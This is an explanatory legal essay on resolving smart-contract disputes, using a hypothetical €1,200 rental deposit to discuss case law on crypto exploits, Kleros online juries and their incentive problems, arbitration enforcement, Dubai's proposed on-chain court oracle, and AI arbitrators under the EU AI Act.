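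A claimant who says that particular tokens still belong to them can ask for an order protecting those tokens. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal mentions a 2018 English order that stopped the removal of specific holdings of bitcoin and ether. It also describes a Canadian case in which the company Copytrack meant to send an investor its own tokens but mistakenly sent more valuable ether. The investor passed the ether on, and the Canadian court allowed Copytrack to trace and recover about C$400,000 worth of it from whoever held it.

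The deposit is in tokens worth one euro each. Companies that issue such tokens can usually block an address, so the tenant could seek an order against the issuer as well as the landlord. Neither order is worth seeking for €1,200, because preparing the application would probably cost more. The tenant may not qualify for one anyway, since a landlord who owns the flat is unlikely to vanish. A pseudonymous thief is much more likely to, but may have moved the tokens before the claimant finds a lawyer.

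### Quoine v B2C2: what did the programmer know?

The claimant must then prove what the parties agreed, which is difficult if two programs made the deal. *Quoine* is the leading case on this, although it concerned trading software on a company's own exchange, not a smart contract on a blockchain.

B2C2 traded on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program made about 98% of the standing offers to buy and sell on Quoine's exchange, so the offers ran out over the next six days. On 19 April, the thin market caused the exchange's software to flag two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

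B2C2 was offering the best price left. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written software that needed a price even when the market was empty, and had set a fallback of 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, compared with about 12 at the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades, which was easy because it kept all the balances on its own system.

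B2C2 sued and won. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible", and the court found no other term that allowed Quoine to cancel. Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had mistakenly believed they were paying roughly the market price. The court replied that their real mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the trades.

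Even a mistake about the price would have helped Quoine only if B2C2 had known of it, or should have known and had behaved unconscionably. Since a program knows nothing, the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. It chose the programmer's, at least for software that always gives the same output for the same input. The court therefore asked whether Boonen, who wrote the program, knew or should have known that only somebody making a mistake would accept a price of 10 bitcoin, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. On the morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", which suggests that he had not set out to exploit such a mistake.

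Two commentators objected that a programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet, so anyone who traded by algorithm would be immune. The court answered that it is enough for the programmer to foresee the type of mistake. Anything the programmer or the person running the program learns later, but before the contract is made, also counts. A trader who discovers that the market is broken and leaves the program running to profit from it can therefore lose the money.

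One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would immediately have recognised a fundamental error. That test seems fairer when the price is 250 times the market rate, but it would make traders less sure that a completed trade will stand.

The judge did not order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin to B2C2. The price of bitcoin had risen so much by the time of the trial that the judge thought such an order would cause Quoine substantial hardship, and left B2C2 to claim damages instead.

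If our landlord learned that showers set off the sensor and kept the contract running in the hope of a payout, the tenant could use the court's reasoning about later knowledge in *Quoine*. The case also suggests that a letting agency may be liable if it uses an upgrade key to take money back without a right to do so, even if the original payment looked absurd.

### SKAT v Solo Capital: can someone deceive a machine?

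Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, sued traders in London over a much larger sum, alleging that they had tricked it into refunding tax on dividends. It lost because it could not show that a lie had misled any person or system. Between 2012 and 2015, SKAT paid about £1.4 billion in 4,170 refunds. The refund claims came from "cum-ex" trades, in which investors agree to sell shares before a dividend and deliver them afterwards, making it unclear who owned the shares when the dividend was due.

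In *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP and others* (2025), the Commercial Court judge found that none of the claims made to SKAT, the Danish tax authority, was valid under Danish tax law. But according to the court's summary, the alleged misstatements had not misled SKAT into paying, and its controls were "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent". Sanjay Shah, one of the main defendants, had compared the Danish system to a street sign inviting people to help themselves.

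Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) explains that automation mattered because no person had relied on the statements in the forms. The employee who processed the refunds did not have to analyse the contents of the forms. Under English law, a computer system can rely on a statement if its designers built it on the basis that whoever supplied the information was telling the truth. SKAT produced no evidence that anyone had designed its system that way, and it paid when a form was complete.

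This result depended on the claims SKAT chose, which all required proof that particular statements misled it. SKAT did not argue that receiving an invalid refund was enough to make someone liable. The judge did not blame SKAT for failing to spot a fraud, and a victim's failure to do so is no defence to a fraud claim. The result may still look perverse, because an organisation with no checks seems to lose a protection that a more careful one would have. Courts elsewhere reached different results. Shah and several others have criminal convictions in Denmark, and a New York jury awarded SKAT $500 million against a number of parties. The Court of Appeal in London will hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027, so the English ruling may change.

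Suppose the landlord poured water on the sensor. The tenant could argue that the deposit contract, unlike SKAT's system, was built to pay only for real damage, and use the lease to prove it. A safer claim would be that the landlord broke the lease by keeping money that was not due, because that claim doesn't depend on what the software relied on.

A claimant can get a default judgment when a defendant fails to respond. One defendant in the SKAT case, Syntax GIS, owed about DKK 2.45 billion under such a judgment. A court can also enter a default judgment against the owner of an anonymous wallet, but the claimant cannot collect until they find the owner or some assets.

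### When somebody else holds the key, and when nobody does

A court can sometimes recover tokens without the thief's cooperation. In February 2022, an attacker took tokens worth about $320 million from Wormhole, a bridge for moving assets between blockchains. The attacker later placed some of the proceeds in vaults that ran on software from the company Oasis, whose administrators could upgrade part of the code. A year after the theft, the High Court in London ordered the recovery of those assets, and the administrators used their key to make the recovery possible. The network processed the transfer like any other, and the records of earlier transactions stayed unchanged.

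People can also undo a transaction without a court by agreeing to change the ledger's software. In June 2016, an attacker exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund built from smart contracts on Ethereum, and drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. In July, most of Ethereum's users and operators adopted an update that moved the ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it. Those who objected kept running the old software, and their version of the ledger survives as Ethereum Classic.

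The DAO's investors got a remedy that no court could easily have given them, but the process offered no hearing before an independent decision-maker. It also depended on how many people cared, so a tenant with €1,200 at stake could not expect a blockchain to be split for them. Gnosis Chain, another blockchain, has made a similar change to recover $9 million after a theft, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

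If nobody holds a key to the contract, a court may have nobody to give an order to. The clearest example is *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, which a US appeals court decided in November 2024. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum, because North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. The law let the Treasury block foreigners' "property". The mixer's developers had given up the power to change its main contracts, and the court held that these were not property because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. They could not have stopped the code from running.

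*Van Loon* interprets a sanctions law and does not stop courts from hearing claims against people who use such code. If no one held a key to the deposit contract, the tenant couldn't get an order to change it, but could still sue the landlord who received the money.

### Does "code is law" work as a defence?

Two American criminal cases have tested the idea that people may take whatever the code lets them take. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of a token issued by Mango Markets, a lending service built from smart contracts. He then used his inflated holdings as collateral to borrow about $110 million, which prosecutors say he never intended to repay. Eisenberg called this a legal trading strategy. In 2024, a jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation.

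In 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud and threw out the other two convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong place. Wire fraud requires deception. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that its "borrow" function required users to repay anything. Eisenberg had not lied about the collateral either, because the platform measured its value itself. As in the SKAT case, the claim of deception failed because the system paid out without relying on a false statement.

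The acquittal doesn't establish that everything the code permitted was lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court judged Eisenberg's trading on other exchanges by its effect on the wider market, not by Mango's workings. Prosecutors have appealed. In a December 2025 brief reported by DL News, they argued that "borrow" ordinarily implies repayment, that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest, and that people could pause or change the platform. Their best argument is the one about the user guide, because it suggests that the code was not the whole agreement. The appeal court does not appear to have ruled yet.

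The second defendant, Jonathan Spalletta, was convicted. According to the prosecutors' account in Townhall's *Maryland Man Convicted of $50M Crypto Heist* (2026), he twice exploited errors in the smart contracts of Uranium Finance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in April 2021. He first withdrew about $1.4 million in rewards, far more than he was due, and pressed Uranium into letting him keep $386,000 as a supposed fee for finding the bug. Less than three weeks later, he used another error to take about $53.3 million, and the exchange shut down.

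Spalletta's lawyers told the jury that the government couldn't show "whose fingers were on the keyboard" (Law360, *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*). They also made the "code is law" argument that Spalletta had used only publicly available functions of the contracts, without false credentials or malicious code. In closing, they said that the exchange itself had not been "damaged" (Bishop 2026, *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears*). On 7 October 2026, after just over two hours, the jury convicted Spalletta of computer fraud and money laundering. The judge will sentence Spalletta on 16 February 2027 (The Straits Times, *Pokemon collector found guilty in US$55 million crypto hack case*).

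The different charges probably explain much of the contrast. Eisenberg's wire fraud charge depended on deception, while the defence's argument about damage suggests that Spalletta's computer fraud charge depended on harm to a system. A jury may also be more willing to convict someone who exploits a plain coding error than someone who manipulates a price. Neither case settles the matter, but a defendant who argues that "code is law" can cite Eisenberg's acquittal, which is under appeal, and will have to distinguish Spalletta's quick conviction.

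The authorities seized about $31 million in cryptocurrency even though Spalletta had put money through Tornado Cash. They could spend years on the case because the sum was so large, but they would not do that for a single deposit.

### Terms that code cannot waive

A landlord can be right about what the code meant and still lose because the term was unlawful. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and duties to the consumer's detriment. Written terms must also be in plain, intelligible language. The Law Commission doubted that a term written only in code would meet the similar British requirement, since most consumers can't read code. A business relying on such a term should explain it in ordinary words before the consumer agrees.

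These rules can cover rented homes. In *Asbeek Brusse* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice applied the directive to a lease between a commercial landlord and private tenants in the Netherlands. It held that a national court must disregard an unfair penalty clause rather than reduce the penalty. If a clause that forfeits a whole €1,200 deposit at the first sign of damp is unfair, the judge can't reduce the forfeit to €600. Once the necessary facts are before the court, the judge must also raise the unfairness if the tenant doesn't, which matters for people without lawyers.

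The directive protects consumers only against businesses, so it may not cover a tenant who rents a spare flat from a private person. National tenancy law often protects the tenant instead. In England, most private landlords must protect a deposit in an approved scheme within 30 days, and a landlord who doesn't can owe the tenant between one and three times the deposit. A smart contract that isn't part of an approved scheme would not satisfy that rule, however reliably it held the money.

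None of this stops the code from transferring the €1,200 under an unfair term, and the consumer then has to get the money back. Consumer groups and regulators can ask a court to forbid a business from using an unfair standard term, which helps future tenants without requiring each of them to sue.

### Suing for €1,200

The tenant can simply argue that the lease allows deductions only for damage, that there was no damage, and that the landlord must return the money. The tenant can prove the payment from the ledger, and in many countries the landlord then has to justify keeping it. Photographs of the wall and a plumber's note may be enough evidence. The court would need a Solidity expert only if the parties disagreed about what the code instructed, and the judge could then ask how a "reasonable coder" would have read it.

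Many countries have a simplified procedure for small claims, which people can use without a lawyer. The EU also has one for cross-border claims of up to €5,000, and it covers money claims arising from a lease. Suppose that the tenant pays a €100 court fee, which the landlord must refund if the tenant wins, and spends €200 worth of time and preparation, which nobody refunds. Suppose also that the tenant has a 70% chance of winning and, after a win, an 85% chance of collecting the money. The expected gain from suing is

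0.70 × 0.85 × €1,300 − €300 ≈ €474.

On these figures, the claim is worth bringing. But if the tenant also needs an €800 report on the sensor and cannot recover its cost, the expected result is a loss of about €326, even though the case is strong, and a landlord who knows this has little reason to settle.

If the contract still held the money, the landlord would have to sue instead. With the same costs, a 30% chance of winning and no difficulty collecting, the landlord could expect to gain only €90, or to lose €710 if the case needed the report. When a dispute is too expensive to litigate, the money therefore tends to stay where the code put it, regardless of who is right.

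In many places, a tenant who wins and still lives in the flat can also deduct the judgment debt from the rent, without paying for a bailiff. Withholding rent before a judgment is much riskier, because the landlord may treat the missing rent as arrears and try to evict the tenant.

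## Can private arbitrators or online juries replace a court?

The deposit contract can also hold the €1,200 until somebody the landlord and tenant chose in advance makes a ruling. That could be an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose ruling, called an award, binds both sides, or a panel of strangers who vote online. The main attraction is that the winner doesn't have to chase the loser for the money, because the contract already holds it.

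### How the code hands over a dispute

The version with a 14-day challenge period needs only a few more lines of code. When the tenant objects to a claim, the code freezes the disputed sum and accepts a ruling only from the blockchain address that the programmer wrote into the contract. The arbitrator signs a message with that address's private key, and the code pays whoever the message names. The code doesn't check whether the ruling is right or whether the arbitrator listened to the tenant.

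The parties must agree in advance on the possible rulings. If the code allows only "pay the landlord" and "pay the tenant", an arbitrator who finds €80 of damage has to choose between two wrong answers. The parties also need a plan in case the arbitrator dies or loses the key. A thief who steals the key can offer either side a favourable ruling for money.

### How Kleros works

In Kleros, an online jury system on Ethereum, the authorised address belongs to another smart contract, which collects the jurors' votes. *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) describes the design as of that year and mentions rental deposits as a possible use.

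The parties name Kleros in their contract, choose one of its specialised "courts", set the number of jurors and list the options jurors can vote for. Under one arrangement in the paper, each side deposits the jurors' fees when a dispute arises, and the winner gets its deposit back. If one side doesn't pay, the other wins without any juror seeing the case.

People who want to serve as jurors stake PNK, Kleros's own token, as a security deposit. The software draws jurors at random, and someone who stakes twice as much is twice as likely to be picked for each seat. It can pick the same person twice, which gives them two votes.

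The jurors read the evidence and the court's written policy. Each juror submits a scrambled vote that nobody can read and the juror can't change, then reveals it once voting closes. The option with the most votes wins. Jurors who chose it share the fees and the tokens that the other jurors lose.

A dissatisfied party can appeal by paying for a new panel with twice as many jurors plus one, so three jurors become seven and then fifteen. After several rounds, the case may move to a more general court with a larger pool of jurors. The final result also determines which jurors from earlier rounds get paid, so a juror outvoted in the first round can still profit if the final result matches their vote.

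Jurors usually can't verify each other's honesty, so Kleros relies on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. If two strangers have to meet in New York without having agreed on a time or place, many will choose noon at Grand Central Terminal, because they expect the other person to think of it too. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. Kleros assumes that the honest answer is the focal point of a dispute, so that jurors who try to match the majority will vote honestly.

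### How often would the jury be right?

Suppose each of three jurors is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. With seven jurors, this rises to about 97%. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, named after the French mathematician who published it in 1785. By the same theorem, if each juror is right less than half the time, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

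Independence between jurors is a strong assumption. Suppose a misleading photograph fools every juror in 15% of cases, and each juror is right 94% of the time in the rest. Each juror is still right in 80% of all cases, but a panel of any size can be right in at most 85%. The table compares these possibilities and assumes a fee of €15 per juror.

| Jurors | Independent, each right 80% of the time | Same, but with shared errors | Independent, each right 40% of the time | Votes needed for a majority | Fees |
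| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 35% | 2 | €45 |
| 7 | 97% | 85% | 29% | 4 | €105 |
| 15 | 99.6% | 85% | 21% | 8 | €225 |

The reward for voting with the majority can itself make jurors' errors less independent. Suppose a juror earns €15 for voting with the majority and loses €25 for voting against it. The juror believes the tenant but thinks there is a 70% chance that the others will trust the sensor and vote for the landlord. A vote for the tenant then loses €13 on average, while a vote for the landlord gains €3. If every juror reasons this way, the landlord can win even though no juror believes the landlord. Cyberjustice's *Kleros* similarly objects that the answer jurors converge on may not be just.

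In a reply on the same site, Kleros argues that staking and appeals make lazy voting lose money on average, but that depends on the size of the penalty. Lesaege and colleagues give a formula for a juror's expected earnings, which can be applied to a court where landlords win 70% of cases. With three jurors, a €15 fee, a €25 penalty and other jurors who pick the winning side 80% of the time, someone who always votes for the landlord without reading anything earns about €9.70 per case. A careful juror earns about €14.70, so lazy voting is more profitable if reading the file takes more than about €5 worth of time. The lazy juror would lose money only if the penalty exceeded about €99, and a penalty that high might also discourage careful people from serving.

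Bribery can be cheap. Suppose the landlord promises €41 to every juror who votes for the landlord, but only if the landlord loses. If the others vote for the tenant, a juror who takes the bribe loses €25 and receives €41, gaining €16 instead of the €15 for voting with the majority. If the others vote for the landlord, the juror also does better by voting for the landlord. Jurors who care only about money will therefore all vote for the landlord, who wins and pays no bribes.

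Lesaege and colleagues discuss this trick, which they call a p+ε attack. The briber needs enough money to make the promise believable, and jurors can make the attack expensive by taking the bribe only some of the time. Appeals also help, because the briber has to win over a larger panel each time. But an appeal protects the tenant only if somebody pays for it. Kleros lets outsiders fund an appeal for a share of the other side's stake if the appeal succeeds, and they would probably be more willing to fund one against an obvious injustice than in a close case.

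### Is it a fair hearing?

Kleros can notify the parties by email, but whether a message on a ledger or in a spam folder counts as proper notice depends on the circumstances. A party who doesn't pay the fee loses by default, so a tenant who misses the message loses without a hearing.

The hearing consists of written evidence, which is reasonable for a small sum. A larger problem is which rules the jurors apply. Kleros's token holders vote on the courts' policies, which the paper compares to the laws in a traditional justice system. If local tenancy law limits the landlord to the proven cost of repairs but the policy requires jurors to enforce the contract as written, a conscientious juror could give the landlord the tenant's whole deposit.

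Random selection stops either side from picking a friendly juror. But the jurors are pseudonymous, so the tenant can't find out whether one of them is the landlord. A landlord who held 30% of the tokens staked in a court would control at least two of three seats in about 22% of cases. The paper proposes courts that admit only registered humans, with one vote each, which would make such control harder.

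Online juries may also fail to explain their decisions. Kleros can require jurors to justify their votes, but Lesaege and colleagues admit that software can't easily distinguish a meaningful justification from a random string of characters. They propose letting people challenge a juror's conduct before a separate panel.

The appeal is more generous than those in many small-claims systems, because a new and larger panel can vote on the whole case. Under the policy of Kleros's General Court, however, jurors who lack the skills needed for a specialised dispute are supposed to uphold the earlier ruling unless they see evidence of an attack. A tenant whose appeal went to such jurors would pay for a larger panel without getting a second opinion on the wall.

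### Giving up the right to a court

People can waive the right to a court under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but only freely, lawfully and unequivocally. In *Suda v. Czech Republic* (2010), two companies had agreed that private arbitrators would settle disputes over what minority shareholders should receive for their shares. Suda, one of those shareholders, had not signed the agreement, but the Czech courts refused to hear the case and left it to the arbitrators. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because Suda had not waived the right to a court, and the arbitrators were not a tribunal established by law and did not have to sit in public.

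Signing an arbitration agreement doesn't always waive the right to a fair trial. *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018) concerned two athletes who had lost before the Court of Arbitration for Sport. Claudia Pechstein, a speed skater, could not compete professionally without accepting arbitration, so the European Court of Human Rights treated it as compulsory and required the safeguards of a fair trial. It found a violation because the arbitrators had refused her a public hearing about her doping ban. The footballer Adrian Mutu had not been forced to accept arbitration, but he had objected to one of the arbitrators, so he had not unequivocally waived his right to an impartial tribunal. But the European Court rejected both athletes' complaints about the arbitrators' independence.

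A tenant who could easily have rented another flat without such a clause is more like Mutu. But if every large agency in the city uses the same deposit contract, the tenant is more like Pechstein, and a pseudonymous jury that gives no reasons would be hard to defend as a substitute for a court.

EU consumer law is stricter when the landlord or agency is a business. Under the 1993 directive on unfair terms, a term may be unfair if it hinders a consumer from going to court, particularly by requiring arbitration not covered by legal provisions. In *Mostaza Claro* (2006), a Spanish consumer lost an arbitration about a mobile phone contract, during which she had not objected to the arbitration clause. The Court of Justice held that a court asked to annul the award still had to consider whether the clause was unfair.

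Under a 2013 directive on consumer disputes, an agreement to use an officially approved dispute body also does not bind the consumer if it was made before the dispute arose and takes away the right to sue. The directive covers sales and services, and it is arguable whether a lease counts. But it would be odd if an agency could impose an unapproved online jury when it could not impose an approved body. In English law, an arbitration clause is automatically unfair to a consumer for money claims of up to £5,000. An agency could still offer arbitration after the dispute has started, when the tenant knows what is at stake.

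### Would a court enforce the ruling?

A winner who needs a court's help abroad can use the New York Convention of 1958, which makes arbitral awards enforceable in more than 170 jurisdictions. The loser can resist if the arbitration agreement was invalid, if they had no proper notice or chance to present their case, if the arbitrators decided something outside the agreement, or if the panel or procedure was not what the parties had agreed. A court can also refuse enforcement if a court in the place where the award was made has set it aside. Even if the loser doesn't object, the court can refuse when local law doesn't allow arbitration of that kind of dispute or enforcement would violate public policy. It can't refuse just because the arbitrator misjudged the evidence.

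Courts take the right to answer a claim seriously. Mondaq's *DIFC Court Of Appeal Sets Aside Key Parts Of DIAC Arbitral Award* describes an April 2026 ruling in Dubai that threw out part of an award against a bank, because that part rested on a claim the bank's opponent first raised after the hearing and the bank never had a chance to respond. The same reasoning would protect a tenant who defended a claim about damp and then lost over scratched floorboards that nobody had mentioned.

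It is doubtful that a Kleros vote is an arbitral award, and *Guessing Is Not Judging* (Hochgürtel and Eidenmüller, 2026) argues that it isn't. An arbitrator tries to find the best-justified answer, while a Kleros juror earns money by predicting how the majority will vote. Disputes with an obvious answer tend to settle, so those that reach jurors seldom have one, and the answer jurors converge on may reflect a shared prejudice. On this view, even a correct prediction is not a judgment, because nobody had to weigh the arguments or test them in discussion.

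The argument about focal points seems too pessimistic for simple facts. If one party dishonestly denies that an obviously dry wall is dry, the truth may well be the easiest answer to predict. The point about judging is harder to answer, and the best reply is that arbitration rests on the parties' agreement. Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox* suggests that they might even agree to settle a dispute by a coin toss or a chess game, with the arbitrator as referee, if this didn't violate public policy.

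In the deposit dispute, whether the vote counts as an arbitration award matters mostly to the loser, because the code pays the winner either way. If it is an award, a court will normally refuse to hear the merits again, and a tenant who lost the vote has to challenge it on narrow grounds. If it isn't, the tenant has a better chance of bringing an ordinary claim under the lease, though the landlord may argue that they had both agreed by contract to accept the vote.

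### The Mexican award

One court has enforced an arbitration award based on a Kleros vote. On 1 September 2020, a landlord and a tenant in Mexico signed a lease that named an arbitrator and required the arbitrator to obtain a decision from Kleros. The landlord brought a claim, which the arbitrator referred to Kleros on 3 November. By 23 November, three jurors had decided in the landlord's favour. Four days later, the arbitrator issued a signed award in Guadalajara that adopted their decision, and on 28 May 2021 a Mexican court ordered that the award be enforced.

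In *How to Enforce Blockchain Dispute Resolution in Court?*, Virues, a graduate of Kleros's fellowship programme, presents this case as proof that existing law can accommodate blockchain juries, and says the court checked that neither the clause nor the proceedings violated any statute. But Wolters Kluwer notes that the part of the award that states the decision doesn't mention Kleros and reads as if the arbitrator had decided alone. A reader commented there that courts tend to enforce awards almost automatically, and that it is unclear whether the tenant resisted. The case therefore shows that a human arbitrator can turn a jury's vote into an enforceable document, but it is weak evidence that a court would accept the vote by itself or uphold the process against a serious challenge.

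The arbitrator's role also needs to be clearer. If the arbitrator had to follow the jurors' vote, nobody with legal training decided the case, and a court that examines only the award may never look at how the jurors voted. If the arbitrator could depart from the vote, it was more like an expert's opinion. This would protect the parties better, because the arbitrator could reject a vote that ignored tenancy law.

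### Keeping a professional in charge

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers, judges and technologists, published its Digital Dispute Resolution Rules in April 2021. Parties can adopt them with a sentence in a contract or in the code. The Society for Computers and Law appoints the arbitrator, the respondent has three days to send an initial response, and the arbitrator should try to decide within 30 days. The parties have no right to an oral hearing. They can stay anonymous to each other as long as the arbitrator knows who they are. The arbitrator can use a key to move or change the disputed assets directly.

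English arbitration law still applies, so the arbitrator must act impartially and give each side a reasonable opportunity to put its case. The loser can go to court over a serious irregularity, and the parties can't waive that right. However, the rules bind the parties to the result of any "automatic dispute resolution process" they have built in, which can be a vote by a panel or even the decision of an AI agent. A deposit contract that used both Kleros and these rules might leave the professional arbitrator with little to decide.

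Cost is the other difficulty. Three hours of an arbitrator's time at €200 an hour would use up half the deposit. The rules are much better suited to two companies arguing over a large escrow.

Dubai's proposal would let a court do the same job. The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) is a financial zone with its own English-language courts. EconoTimes' *DIFC Courts Propose On-Chain Enforcement for Digital Asset Rulings* (2026) reports that those courts published a white paper on a "Dispute Resolution Oracle" on 5 November 2026, though other outlets give the date as 9 November. Parties would name a court or another qualified forum before they transact. If a dispute arose, the contract would freeze the contested asset, people would decide the case off the blockchain, and the oracle would send back their ruling as an instruction the contract could carry out.

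The safeguards address many of the weaknesses of a simple key-holder. The Paypers' *DIFC Courts outlines on-chain dispute oracle* (2026) explains that the freeze would cover only the disputed asset and that the forum would review it early. The claimant might have to post a bond, the decision would include reasons, and any review or appeal would depend on the route the parties had agreed. In the DIFC's own model, more than one judicial officer would have to approve an instruction, each with a separate key, according to the Emirates news agency WAM.

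An appeal is of limited use if the code has already paid the winner, so the contract should hold the money until the deadline to appeal has passed. Requiring a bond discourages a landlord from freezing a deposit out of spite, but a tenant who has just lost €1,200 may not be able to afford one.

The system doesn't exist yet. Entrepreneur Middle East's *DIFC Courts Proposes Global Framework for Resolving Digital Asset Disputes* describes five phases, beginning with consultation and tests without real money. EconoTimes reports no pilot date and no blockchain that has adopted the standard. The National's *How Dubai's DIFC Courts want to bring justice to the blockchain* (2026) presents it as a voluntary standard that other jurisdictions could adopt. Adoption elsewhere would matter for a European deposit, since a clause sending a consumer to a court in Dubai would probably be unfair. A local small-claims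 court could use the same kind of oracle instead.

A court can be fast enough for these disputes. HCR Law's *The DIFC Courts* (2026) reports that the DIFC's Small Claims Tribunal typically resolves a case in four to six weeks, which would fit within the deposit contract's 60-day freeze.

### When a court is a remedy in name only

The strongest case for private forums is a small dispute across borders. In the earlier example, a tenant who sued locally for the €1,200 could expect to gain about €474. Suppose instead that the tenant has moved to another continent. Translation and local help cost a further €400, and the chance of collecting after a win falls from 85% to 50%. With the same 70% chance of winning, the expected result is

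0.70 × 0.50 × €1,300 − €700 = −€245.

A sensible tenant would give up. If the contract still held the money and sent the dispute to an online jury, the tenant might risk a €45 fee, refunded after a win, and spend €50 worth of time. At the same 70% chance of winning, the expected gain is about €777. The tenant would do better with the jury than in the local court as long as the chance of winning before the jury was above roughly 46%. A tenant in that position may reasonably prefer a quick, mediocre jury to an excellent judge who will never hear the case.

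But much of the advantage comes from the locked money rather than the jury. If the distant court could send its ruling to the contract, a tenant who won would be certain to collect, and the expected result of suing would rise from a loss of €245 to a gain of €210. The rest of the difference comes from cheaper procedure, which a public court could also offer by deciding small cases online and on written evidence.

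England's tenancy deposit schemes use a similar approach without a blockchain. If the landlord and tenant both agree after a dispute arises, an independent adjudicator reads their evidence and decides, free of charge. If the scheme holds the deposit, it then pays the money out as the adjudicator decided. Either party can refuse adjudication and go to court instead. A smart contract could copy this by offering the tenant a jury or an adjudicator when the landlord makes a claim, and by keeping the money frozen if the tenant chooses a court.

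## May an AI decide the dispute?

An adjudicator who spends an hour on a dispute over a €1,200 deposit may cost a tenth of the deposit. An AI language model could read the lease, photographs and sensor log in a minute for very little. EU law doesn't clearly forbid letting the model decide the dispute. The AI Act regulates such systems, and its preamble reserves the final decision for people, but the preamble isn't binding. Arbitration law is a bigger obstacle. Some countries require a human arbitrator, and elsewhere a court may annul an award if the arbitrator left the decision to a machine.

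### AI in the courtroom under the AI Act

Point 8(a) of the AI Act's Annex III lists as high-risk any AI system meant to help a court research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case. It also covers AI used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", as quoted by Aceris Law, which includes arbitration, mediation and other ways of settling a dispute outside court. A company may still sell a system that drafts judgments, but must comply with the high-risk rules once they apply to Annex III uses in December 2027.

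The European Commission has published examples of what the listing covers. Software that drafts rulings in small claims is high-risk, and no exemption applies because the draft is too close to the decision. Software that only extracts facts from claims and groups similar cases can be exempt, because that task is preparatory. If the software also finds earlier rulings and suggests text for the judgment, the Commission assesses the whole package, so a provider can't avoid the rules by splitting it into harmless modules. A tool that reads a judge's finished draft and points out factual questions the draft hasn't addressed is exempt, provided the tool doesn't suggest the answers.

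The Commission also leaves out a tool that builds a timeline from the evidence, because it only organises the material. That seems too generous, since a timeline that includes the sensor's alarm but omits the shower ten minutes earlier could determine the outcome of the deposit dispute, and a busy adjudicator may not look for the missing entry.

The EU AI Act covers private proceedings only if their outcome has legal effects for the parties (*Recital 61*, 2024). An AI that merely predicts who would win, so that the landlord and tenant can settle, would probably not be high-risk.

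### Does recital 61 bind anyone?

Under the same recital, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". The Court of Justice has long held that a preamble has no binding force and can't override a law's articles, although it can help interpret an unclear article. No article of the AI Act bans AI judges, so a landlord who lost before one could not have the ruling annulled just by citing recital 61. This gap matters little for public courts, because the European Convention and the Charter already guarantee an independent tribunal established by law, and under national laws people are appointed to sit on it.

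A private AI tribunal is harder to classify. Its operator could argue that point 8(a) doesn't apply, because it covers AI that assists somebody and a tribunal with no human members has nobody to assist. A court would probably reject that argument, since the point's phrase "in a similar way" can refer to the work of finding facts and applying law, and the operator's reading would perversely let a provider escape the rules by removing the last human. The provider would then have to let a person override the AI's rulings, which is difficult if the smart contract pays the winner immediately.

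The tenant has a better argument under Article 22 of the GDPR, because a ruling on €1,200 made by software alone is an automated decision with legal effects. Two companies disputing an escrow don't have that protection.

### The AI that drafts the award

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large provider of arbitration, launched its "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025. At first it handled only two-party construction disputes that could be decided on documents alone, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The AAA has since added commercial cases. It trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), and both sides must agree to use it.

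Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays $2,500 and the parties take turns filing their documents, with ten business days for each step. The AI summarises the claims and evidence, and the parties comment on the summaries. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, which becomes an award only when the arbitrator signs it. Afterwards, the arbitrator may correct slips such as a wrong sum but may not reconsider the decision.

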